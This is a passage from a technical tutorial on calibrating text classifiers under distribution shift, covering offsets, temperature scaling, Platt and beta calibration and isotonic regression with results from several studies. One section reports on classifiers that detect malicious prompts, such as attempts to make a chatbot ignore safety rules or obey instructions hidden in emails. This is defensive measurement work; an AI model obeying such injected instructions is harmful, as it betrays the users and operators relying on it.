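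Label shift from 50% to 20% harmful texts would require a correction of about −1.4, less than half of what is needed here. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the first visible change is that fewer texts are harmful. Finding the offset therefore requires knowing why the share of positives changed, as well as what that share is in the target data.

The ranking fails when the new annotators use different criteria, rather than a different cutoff on the same scale. If they stop counting profanity aimed at nobody, only the scores of profane texts need correcting, and no single threshold can correct only those. Careless labelling also lowers the measured AUROC. If annotators mislabel 10% of the texts at random in the balanced example, AUROC drops from 0.921 to 0.837, even though the classifier ranks the texts as well as before.

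### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text were an early example of classifiers that ranked well but had a badly placed threshold. *MAGE* (2023), a benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains documents from 10 domains and texts generated by 27 language models. Its strongest detector was a fine-tuned Longformer, a transformer built for long documents. On domains left out of training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93 but a low average recall, which is the mean of the shares of human and machine texts classified correctly.

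Li and colleagues then moved the decision boundary using 0.1% of the texts from the new domain, which meant four texts for one online debate forum. They averaged the boundaries of ten such classifiers and applied that average to every domain, which notably improved detection. If one boundary works for all the domains, the original boundary probably needed to move in the same direction for each of them.

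On a harder test, with further unseen domains and texts from GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.94 and the average recall after moving the boundary was 86.5%. One can check how good that is. If the scores in both classes are normal with the same spread, as in the running example, the highest average recall that any threshold can reach is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an AUROC of 0.94 this gives 86.4%. Real scores need not be normal, but the agreement suggests that the new boundary recovered nearly everything a threshold could.

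When the test included paraphrased texts, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.75, and by the same formula no threshold could then get above about 68%. *MAGE* attributes the fall to a change in perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Paraphrasing seems to have removed some of the evidence the detector used, whereas a change of domain had mostly shifted its scores.

These detectors and language models are now several generations old. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT on the same benchmark for five epochs. ModernBERT did best, with an AUROC of 0.986 on the familiar domains and 0.943 on four unseen domains with GPT-4 texts. Longformer's figures were 0.99 and 0.94, so the newer encoder ranked texts about as well as Longformer in both settings. AUROC doesn't measure whether ModernBERT's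 threshold carried over any better.

### Malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules or follow instructions hidden in an email. The classifiers were linear probes, which are logistic regressions on the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned transformers. Fomin collected 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total and tested on each dataset after training on the other 17.

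With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in training, to 0.912 when the test dataset was new. For three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. These figures pool the datasets, eleven of which contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so offsets between datasets also affect them. Among the six datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

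The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Differences in class mix explain only part of this range. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, so Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of where each threshold should be if label shift were the only problem.

| Left-out dataset | Malicious share | Threshold expected from label shift | Best threshold found | F1 lost by staying at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
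| BIPIA | 95% | about 0.05 | 0.01 | 17 points |
| deepset | 37% | about 0.5 | 0.01 | 8 points |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 0.5 or slightly below | 0.73 | under 1 point |

BIPIA's low threshold is expected because 95% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.97. The probe also ranked this dataset poorly, with an AUROC of 0.655. The deepset result is more informative because label shift doesn't explain such a low threshold. The probe's scores there must have been too low for some other reason, such as style or a different definition of malicious. On jayavibhav the scores were too high, but this hardly affected F1. A best threshold far from 0.5 can make little difference when few items score between that threshold and 0.5.

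Fomin also ran two fine-tuned DeBERTa transformers, released as prompt-injection detectors, at their default thresholds. One flagged 4.2% of the benign prompts and the other 82.4%. Without an AUROC for either model, we can't tell how much of that difference a new threshold would remove.

### Medical answers in four writing styles

In most studies, the topic, style and class mix all change together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed them separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and paired each with its correct answer and with a wrong one. They then had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. For each of four language models with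 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones on 400 of the questions in textbook style, then tested it on the other 100 in all four styles.

All four styles use the same questions, and half of the test answers in each style are correct, so a change in the best threshold can't come from label shift, a new topic or different labelling rules. For one of the language models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles. This is the most direct evidence here that style alone can shift the scores.

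The range probably exaggerates the effect. Each cutoff comes from only 200 answers. When a probe ranks as weakly as these do, many cutoffs work almost equally well, and which one is best depends on chance. The probes were also badly miscalibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341. If their logits were much too large, a moderate shift would be enough to move the best cutoff from one end of the probability scale to the other, as in the example with 3s.

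Ranking also got worse when the style changed. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and 0.095 lower on the other styles. All four models did worst on clinical shorthand. Testing on medical specialties that were absent from training lowered AUROC by only 0.031. The drop was larger on other collections of exam questions, at 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

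Mishra and colleagues tested whether the form of the questions was the reason by rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style case descriptions without changing the answers. AUROC was 0.561 before the rewriting and 0.559 after, so the form was not the problem. They suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they reached this explanation by eliminating others and did not test it directly.

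### How often does the ranking survive?

In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) found that fine-tuned transformers largely lost their ability to rank mental-health posts when tested on new data. Pall and Yadav fine-tuned BERT-type encoders on 35,556 posts from a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle to classify posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. The AUROC below is an average over the four classes, each compared with all the others, and each result is a mean of five training runs.

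| Model | Kaggle, AUROC / ECE | Reddit, AUROC / ECE | Twitter, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 / 0.060 | 0.645 / 0.229 | 0.596 / 0.506 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 / 0.056 | 0.637 / 0.221 | 0.603 / 0.514 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 / 0.058 | 0.685 / 0.208 | 0.611 / 0.542 |

BERT classified 46% of tweets correctly, compared with 43.6% for calling every tweet normal. A fourth model's earlier training included the Reddit dataset, so its Reddit result is not a fair test. Even so, its AUROC there was only 0.703.

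Post length, the share of depression and the meaning of the labels all changed at once. Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, Reddit comments 13.5 and tweets 19. Depression made up 56.6% of the Kaggle data but 30.1% of the tweets. The Reddit and Twitter datasets have emotion labels, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress.

They argue that this relabelling does not explain the failure, because AUROC fell by similar amounts when they grouped the classes differently. For example, with all three conditions merged into one class, AUROC still fell by 30% to 35% on Reddit for the three models in the table. But every grouping counts a sad tweet as a sign of a mental-health condition, so a classifier that correctly distinguished depression from ordinary sadness would do badly. The study shows that ranking can fail badly when platform and label definition change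 together, but not how much of the failure each change caused.

The next table lists these results with the others. The last column uses the formula from the text detectors to give the average recall that the best possible threshold could reach if the scores were normally distributed. For the mental-health classifiers, this is the average recall when separating one class from the rest.

| Test | AUROC on source | AUROC on target | Best average recall on target |
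|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGE*, Longformer, unseen domains and GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 86% |
| The same detector with paraphrased texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 68% |
| *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ModernBERT | 0.986 | 0.943 | 87% |
| Fomin, Llama 3.1 probe, left-out datasets pooled | 0.996 | 0.912 | 83% |
| Mishra and colleagues, other writing styles | 0.775 | 0.680 | 63% |
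| Mishra and colleagues, MedMCQA | 0.775 | 0.56 | 54% |
| Pall and Yadav, BERT on Reddit | 0.984 | 0.645 | 60% |
| Pall and Yadav, BERT on Twitter | 0.984 | 0.596 | 57% |

These few studies differ too much in design to estimate how often good ranking carries over to new data. They do show that a high AUROC on the source data doesn't reliably predict a high one on new data. BERT on mental-health posts and Longformer on machine-written text both started at about 0.98 or higher, but their AUROCs on new data differed by more than 0.3. Ranking held up best when the new texts came from other domains but the question stayed the same, and worst when the evidence or the meaning of the labels had probably changed as well.

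A classifier can rank new texts poorly even when they contain the information needed to rank them well. Pall and Yadav fine-tuned BERT further on 625 labelled Reddit comments, and its AUROC on the remaining comments rose from 0.642 to 0.819. With 286 labelled tweets, its AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.770. They ran this experiment only once per model, so the exact gains are uncertain.

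## Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling takes much less compute than retraining the classifier on target labels, as Pall and Yadav did. It leaves the classifier unchanged and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T.

### The algorithm

1. Set aside labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Run the classifier on them once and save the logits zᵢ and the labels yᵢ.
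2. Find the positive T with the lowest log loss on these examples. With a single logit, that means minimising

L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(zᵢ/T) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(zᵢ/T))],

where σ is the sigmoid. With more classes, the softmax of zᵢ/T takes its place.

3. Divide all later logits by this T before applying the sigmoid or softmax.

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the earlier example of a classifier with a single weight, the logit was 5 but should have been 2.2, so the best temperature is 5/2.2, or about 2.3.

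The method also works when only the probabilities are available. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each class probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result as rescaling the logits. This fails for probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1.

T is easy to find because log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. According to Mattei and Loureiro, there is a single best value if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, for the same reason that training keeps enlarging the logits of separated examples. A small held-out set may contain no mistakes, so fitting T on it can make an overconfident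 classifier even more confident. One safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, but this would also prevent temperature scaling from correcting an underconfident classifier, such as one trained with a strong focal loss.

Apart from that case, a single parameter has little room to overfit. Suppose the logits are 3s, as in the running example, and we fit T on 200 labelled texts. The true value of T is 3, and the estimate will fall between about 2.4 and 4.1 in 95% of samples. This error raises the expected log loss by only about 0.0025, since by the usual large-sample approximation each parameter fitted on n examples adds about 1/(2n). The correction itself lowers the log loss by 0.210.

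Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing an item's logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds constants has this property. This is an advantage when the classes are right and only the confidence is wrong, but it also means that temperature scaling cannot restore accuracy lost to an offset.

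In 1958, to test whether forecasts were calibrated, the statistician David Cox fitted a multiplier to their log-odds and checked whether it was 1. Temperature scaling fits the same multiplier, written as 1/T, which is the calibration slope with the intercept held at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likewise describes temperature scaling as logistic recalibration without the added constant.

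### Early results on the source domain

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by testing it on 19 combinations of network and dataset. It lowered ECE in 18 of them. These are some of their results:

| Network and dataset | ECE before / after | Log loss before / after | Error rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% / 1.26% | 1.498 / 1.044 | 27.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% / 1.86% | 0.896 / 0.866 | 22.31% |
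| Averaging network, 20 news groups | 8.02% / 4.11% | 0.795 / 0.739 | 20.06% |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews, two classes | 6.63% / 1.84% | 0.337 / 0.274 | 11.81% |
| Averaging network, Reuters news | 0.85% / 0.91% | 0.102 / 0.099 | 2.97% |

The Reuters classifier was the exception, and its ECE was already below 1%.

More flexible corrections did no better on the image datasets. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images to fit them. For the network in the first row, matrix scaling raised ECE to 25.49% and the error rate to 38.77%. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier and constant for each class. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the miscalibration in these networks was almost entirely an error in the scale of the logits.

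Guo and colleagues tested no transformers and assumed that the validation and test data came from the same distribution. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a new domain, where an offset can also appear.

### The running example

In the running example, temperature scaling corrects the scale error completely but can only reduce the harm from an offset.

| Logit before scaling | T | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy at 0.5 |
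|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 1 | 0.566 | 0.103 | 84.1% |
| 3s | 3 | 0.356 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 3(s + 4) | 1 | 3.285 | 0.414 | 57.9% |
| 3(s + 4) | 3 | 1.186 | 0.380 | 57.9% |
| 3(s + 4) | 16 | 0.604 | 0.27 | 57.9% |

If a classifier's logits on the source data are 3s, where s is the correct logit, we fit T = 3, and dividing by 3 fully corrects them. If the logits on the target data are 3(s + 4), dividing by 3 gives s + 4, which is still too high by 4.

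With labels from the target, the best temperature for 3(s + 4) is about 16. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number and cannot subtract an offset, so it can lower the typical harmless text's logit of 6 only by shrinking all the logits. At T = 16, the typical harmless text gets a 59% chance of being harmful and the typical harmful text gets 76%, when the correct figures are 12% and 88%. The log loss of 0.604 is not much better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%, and much worse than the 0.356 achievable with the same scores.

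The loss of confidence also reduces how many texts a system can handle without human review. If the system acts alone when the classifier is at least 90% confident, it would handle 91% of these texts before scaling, with many errors, and about 0.1% at T = 16.

A high best temperature therefore doesn't prove that the logits are too large. The best temperature for s + 4 is about 5.3, even though s + 4 has no scale error. Fitting the calibration slope with a free intercept avoids this mistake.

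A fitted temperature does not guarantee good calibration even on the data used to fit it. A formula derived by Mattei and Loureiro implies that at the best T, the average log loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss we would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. In the last row of the table, both are about 0.60, yet the probabilities are off by 27 percentage points on average. They are too high for most texts and too low for the clearly harmful ones, and the fit balances these errors against each other.

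### Confidence order with three or more classes

An earlier example showed that with three or more classes, rescaling the logits can reorder items by their probability for one class. It can also reorder them by confidence, although each item keeps its top class. Rabanser and Papernot give this example with three classes:

| Item | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
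| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The confidence in the top class is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−dⱼ/T)),

where dⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j. Item 1 has two rivals, each 1 behind. Item 2 has one rival only 0.1 behind and another 3 behind. At T = 1 the close rival makes item 2 the less certain of the two. A higher temperature shrinks every gap, and item 1's two equal rivals then count for more. The items tie at a temperature of about 1.7. With two classes the sum has a single term, so the item with the larger gap is the more confident at every temperature.

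This matters wherever a system compares confidence between items, for example to decide which ones to pass to a person. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that save computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once they are confident enough. In its four-class example, the order of three images by confidence is A, B, C at T = 1, B, A, C at T = 0.3, and A, C, B at T = 3. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to have little practical effect. This fits their CIFAR-100 result, in which temperature scaling hardly changed how well the network chose which images to answer.

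### BERT and RoBERTa on new data

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether a temperature fitted on the source still works on a target. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on a second dataset for the same task:

- **Inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The source was SNLI and the target was MNLI, which covers several genres.
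- **Paraphrase.** The model decides whether two texts mean the same. The source was pairs of questions from the website Quora and the target was pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- **Common sense.** The model picks the most plausible of four continuations. The source was SWAG and the target was HellaSWAG, a harder dataset built to defeat models that rely on statistical quirks.

The temperature T was chosen on held-out source data and applied to both test sets. The best temperature for each target was also found separately. ECE was computed from confidence in the predicted class, using ten bins, and averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

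| Model and target | Accuracy, source / target | Source ECE, before / after | Target ECE, before / after | Best T, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 91.2% / 78.8% | 1.93% / 0.84% | 3.62% / 1.46% | 1.16 / 1.25 |
| BERT, MNLI | 90.0% / 73.5% | 2.54% / 1.14% | 7.03% / 3.61% | 1.20 / 1.41 |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 91.1% / 86.7% | 2.33% / 0.88% | 9.55% / 7.86% | 1.39 / 2.79 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 90.3% / 87.6% | 2.71% / 0.97% | 8.51% / 7.15% | 1.34 / 2.91 |
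| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 82.5% / 41.7% | 1.76% / 0.76% | 11.93% / 11.22% | 1.10 / 2.77 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 79.4% / 34.5% | 2.49% / 0.85% | 12.62% / 12.83% | 0.99 / 3.61 |

Scaling cut ECE on the source data by more than half in every case. How much it helped on the target data depended on how close the best temperature for the source was to the best one for the target. The rows are ordered by the ratio between these two temperatures, from smallest to largest. Scaling removed 60% of the target ECE in the first row and a smaller share in each row after that, until in the last row it raised the ECE slightly. BERT needed almost no correction on SWAG, so the temperature fitted there barely changed its HellaSWAG probabilities, although the best temperature for them was 3.61.

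An offset probably doesn't explain that 3.61. Models for multiple-choice tasks usually score each continuation with the same head, so an amount added to all four scores cancels in the softmax. The logits were too large for the evidence that remained. BERT's accuracy on HellaSWAG was only about ten points above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had also largely lost the ability to pick the right continuation. The paraphrase result looks more like good ranking with wrong probabilities, since accuracy fell by only three or four points while ECE more than tripled. But Desai and Durrett report no AUROC, so their study supports a scale error on new data but doesn't establish that ranking stayed intact.

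They also found that the two transformers were generally better calibrated on new data than two older networks without pre-training. On HellaSWAG, the older networks had ECEs of 40% and 20%. On TwitterPPDB, however, one of the older networks had an ECE of 8.38%, slightly lower than that of either transformer.

**Label smoothing.** Desai and Durrett repeated the experiment with label smoothing, which keeps the logits from growing without limit during training. They gave the true class a target of 0.9. On the source data this raised ECE from about 2% to between 6% and 10%. On the targets, the results depended on how different the new data were:

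| Model and target | Ordinary training, with source T | Label smoothing, unscaled | Label smoothing, with source T |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1.46% | 4.50% | 5.93% |
| BERT, MNLI | 3.61% | 3.74% | 4.05% |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 7.86% | 8.91% | 5.31% |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 7.15% | 6.30% | 5.78% |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 11.22% | 2.14% | 2.23% |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 12.83% | 5.73% | 5.34% |

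Smoothing was clearly better on HellaSWAG, but ordinary training with temperature scaling was better on MNLI. As with the image models that Minderer and colleagues studied, the smoothed models' underconfidence on the source data probably cancels some of the overconfidence that a new domain adds. Desai and Durrett don't explain why temperature scaling raised the smoothed models' ECE on all three source datasets. If the models were simply underconfident there, a temperature fitted to the true labels should have lowered it.

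### Later tests on shifted data

Newer studies mostly agree that a temperature fitted on source data can't be relied on for other data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of good ranking with bad probabilities. The researchers trained nine image classifiers, including two fine-tuned transformers, to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They fitted T on 770 validation images from the training pool and tested on the dataset's 618 official test images.

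The test images differed from the training pool. A separate classifier distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.697, and 0.898 for healthy children. The AUROC was only 0.542 for distinguishing Vangala and colleagues' own training images from their validation images.

| Classifier | AUROC on test | Test ECE before T | Test ECE after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.974 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
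| Swin-T (transformer) | 0.969 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.970 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.949 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.173 | 0.194 |

Across all nine classifiers, the average ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.169, but ECE rose in 9 of 26 training runs. The average fitted temperature was 1.41, but it was below 1 in 9 runs, which made the classifier more confident.

The results for ViT-B/16 suggest that much of the remaining error was an offset. Its average recall over the two classes was 74.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 81.1% at a threshold chosen on the validation images. At the second threshold, it caught 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 62.6% of the healthy children. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.974 would allow an average recall of about 91.5%. Across the classifiers, choosing the threshold on the test labels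 would have raised average recall by another 8.3 points, which no temperature could have done.

Vangala and colleagues also split the Brier score into a calibration part, where lower is better, and a resolution part, which measures how well the scores separate the classes and where higher is better. The calibration part rose from 0.0655 to 0.0705 after scaling, which they take as a sign that scaling made calibration worse. But resolution also rose, from 0.1078 to 0.1173. Temperature scaling cannot change how much information a two-class model's scores contain, so the increase in resolution must come from the way they grouped the predictions. Resolution rose more than the calibration part did, which implies that the Brier score improved slightly. The ECE figures are better evidence that the correction did not carry over.

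Another study of chest X-rays, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), fitted T on one collection, CheXpert, and applied it to another, MIMIC-CXR. ECE improved slightly at best, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. This rise was inevitable because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. It is still a good reason to use other measures alongside ECE, because a wrong prediction may mislead a doctor more when its confidence is high. Log loss would show whether the gain from higher confidence in correct predictions outweighed the harm from higher confidence in wrong ones.

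*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images improved calibration on other clear images but not on heavily clouded ones. On the cloudy images, the average ECE of models pre-trained on satellite data was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The encoders were frozen, so fine-tuned ones might behave differently.

Choosing T differently can help somewhat. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) chose T by minimising a smooth version of ECE, in which each prediction belongs partly to several bins, instead of log loss. On CIFAR images this gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling, especially when the images were corrupted. Some of that improvement is expected, because they judged the method by nearly the same quantity it minimises.

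Fitting T on labelled target data avoids the problem of reusing a value fitted on other data, but temperature scaling still cannot improve the ranking or remove an offset. Pall and Yadav therefore recommend it for their mental-health classifiers only where retraining would take too much computation.

### Annotators who disagree

The best temperature also depends on what the labels represent. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would call a text harmful. Its majority label is "harmful", and a classifier that predicts majority labels perfectly should give that label a probability of 100%. If the probability is meant to be the chance that a randomly chosen person would call the text harmful, it should be 70%, and a temperature fitted to majority labels will be too low.

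Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this on two datasets with many judgements per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 for each photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair in an inference task. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full spread of judgements on half of the test items, then compared the two on the other half. The study made nine comparisons, using three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10H and three BERT-type encoders on each of ChaosNLI's two parts, which are drawn from SNLI and MNLI.

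The temperature fitted to the spread of judgements was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the lower temperature worsened the Brier score against the human judgements by 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. Isotonic regression fitted to the two kinds of label showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling.

Annotator disagreement probably does not fully explain the sentence results. The ChaosNLI pairs are unusually ambiguous, and Dogah fitted the lower temperature to single labels on separate validation data, so the comparison also includes a change of domain. If the kind of label were the only difference, the lower temperature should have given a lower ECE against the majority labels. It did so in only one of the six sentence comparisons. For BERT-base on the MNLI part, ECE was 0.204 with the lower temperature and 0.054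 with the higher one. This suggests that the lower temperature was too low for these pairs, even for predicting the majority vote.

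## Recalibration with labelled target data

Temperature scaling can't remove an offset, but recalibrating on a modest number of labelled examples from the target domain can. Repairs range from setting one new threshold to retraining the classification head. The table shows what most of them would do in the running example, where the target logits are z = 3(s + 4), if labels were unlimited.

| Repair | Numbers to fit | Accuracy | Log loss |
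|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.9% | 3.285 |
| Threshold moved to z = 12 | 1 | 84.1% | 3.285 |
| Intercept of −12 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.566 |
| Slope of 1/3 and intercept of −4 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.356 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 84.1% | 0.356 |
| Isotonic regression | up to one per text | 84.1% | 0.356 |

### A new threshold

At z = 12 a text has an even chance of being harmful, so moving the threshold there restores the accuracy. This changes only which texts the classifier flags, so the probabilities stay as wrong as before.

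One way to choose a threshold is to try every value on the labelled texts and keep the most accurate. TheRESULT is noisy because only texts near the boundary affect the choice. With 100 labelled texts from the running example, a large-sample approximation gives the chosen threshold a standard error of about 0.6 in units of s, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Fitting an intercept and deriving the threshold from it uses every label and roughly halves the standard error, provided the scale of the logits is right.

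Setting a threshold for a fixed false-positive rate requires only labelled harmless texts. With 1,000 of them, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score flags ten, or 1%.

### An intercept

This repair adds the same number a to every logit. The value with the lowest log loss on the labelled texts satisfies

Σᵢ σ(zᵢ + a) = Σᵢ yᵢ,

so the average probability matches the share of positives. In the running example a is −12. That leaves logits of 3s, with the boundary in the right place and the scale still three times too large.

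If we already know from the source data that the logits are three times too large, we can divide them by 3 and use the target labels to fit only the intercept, which is −4 here. But this assumes that the scale error is the same in both domains, and in Desai and Durrett's tests the best temperature on the target was often two or three times the one on the source.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a risk model in a new hospital. They call the intercept-only repair "recalibration in the large". It fits a new regression in which the old log-odds have a fixed coefficient of 1 and only the intercept is estimated. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes it as the method for cases where the outcome may be more or less common than before. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic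 obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* uses it to adapt a model built on combined data to one target group.

### Slope and intercept

The next step is to fit both numbers in

corrected logit = a + bz.

With b = 1/3 and a = −4, the running example gives z/3 − 4 = (s + 4) − 4 = s. Accuracy returns to 84.1% and log loss to 0.356, the lowest value these scores allow. This correction uses the same regression that measures calibration. Machine learning researchers call it Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Clinical statisticians call it logistic recalibration.

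A positive slope b leaves the ranking unchanged. A fitted slope near or below zero is a sign that the ranking has failed or that there are too few labels.

According to the stroke study, logistic recalibration assumes that the predictors keep their relative effects, while their absolute effect may grow or shrink. For a transformer, this means multiplying all the weights of the classification head by the same factor b and changing its constant, so a feature that has become misleading keeps the same influence relative to the others.

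Platt scaling should take the logit as input rather than the probability p. No choice of A and B makes σ(Ap + B) equal to p across the whole range, so fitting this curve would distort probabilities that are already well calibrated. Using p also makes it hard to separate logits such as 12 and 18, because both give probabilities very close to 1.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* argues that updating the intercept alone is usually insufficient if the original model came from a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted. The same applies to many fine-tuned transformers, since training enlarges their logits. Clinical studies often try both repairs. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* did so for two existing models. It added no new predictors because that would have been like building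 a new model, which would need its own external validation. *The psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC) for young people with psychosis* developed a model in the UK and tested it on two other European samples. It re-estimated the slope and intercept where the calibration plots looked poor, which gave each site its own version.

Small sites have the greatest difficulty with recalibration. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined a large academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas, and the obstacle for small hospitals was a shortage of local data. For some experiments, it combined the calibration intercept and slope into one distance from their ideal values of 0 and 1. This treats an error of 0.5 in the intercept as being as serious as an error of 0.5 in the slope, although the two can affect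 the probabilities very differently.

*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes two ways to use target data. The first is to build the model on all the data and then recalibrate it on the target patients. The second is to build it only on the other data and keep the target patients for recalibration. The second is safer for transformers because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly, so recalibrating on training texts would make oversized logits look justified.

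### Beta calibration

Slope and intercept apply the same correction to confident positives and confident negatives. Beta calibration allows two different slopes:

corrected probability = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c).

When the logit is far below zero, ln p is close to the logit and ln(1 − p) is close to zero, so the slope is about a. When the logit is far above zero, the slope is about b. With a = 1, b = 1/3 and c = 0, a logit of −3 hardly changes, while a logit of 3 becomes 0.97, which lowers the probability from 95% to 72%. These values suit a classifier that is overconfident only in its positive predictions. As *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains, setting a = b gives Platt scaling, and setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling.

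Positive values of a and b preserve the order of the scores, and *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* keeps them positive by fitting their logarithms. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applies the method to an overconfident naive Bayes classifier but writes the formula with a plus sign before b. In that form, an order-preserving fit has a negative b, so published values of b are comparable only if the formulas use the same sign before b.

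In beta calibration, the slope always changes around a stated probability of 50%. In the running example, about 92% of the target logits lie above that point, so the labels provide little information about a, and the method works almost like slope-and-intercept recalibration. If the aim is to correct confident positives and negatives separately, a large offset should therefore be removed first.

### Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction

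Isotonic regression can follow any non-decreasing curve, but *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) notes that it tends to overfit small datasets.

The problem is worst at the ends of the score range. Suppose we fit isotonic regression on 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts from the running example. About 20 of the harmful texts will score above every harmless one, and isotonic regression gives that whole region a 100% probability of being harmful. If we then take a test set of the same size, the highest-scoring harmless text across both sets is equally likely to be in either. So about half the time, at least one harmless test text gets a 100% probability of being harmful, which makes the log loss infinite. The low end has the same problem.

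Venn–Abers prediction reduces this risk by running isotonic regression twice for each new text, once with the text added as a negative and once as a positive. If the results are p₀ and p₁, a common way to combine them is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For a new text scoring above all 20 of those harmful texts, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 20/21, so p is about 95%.

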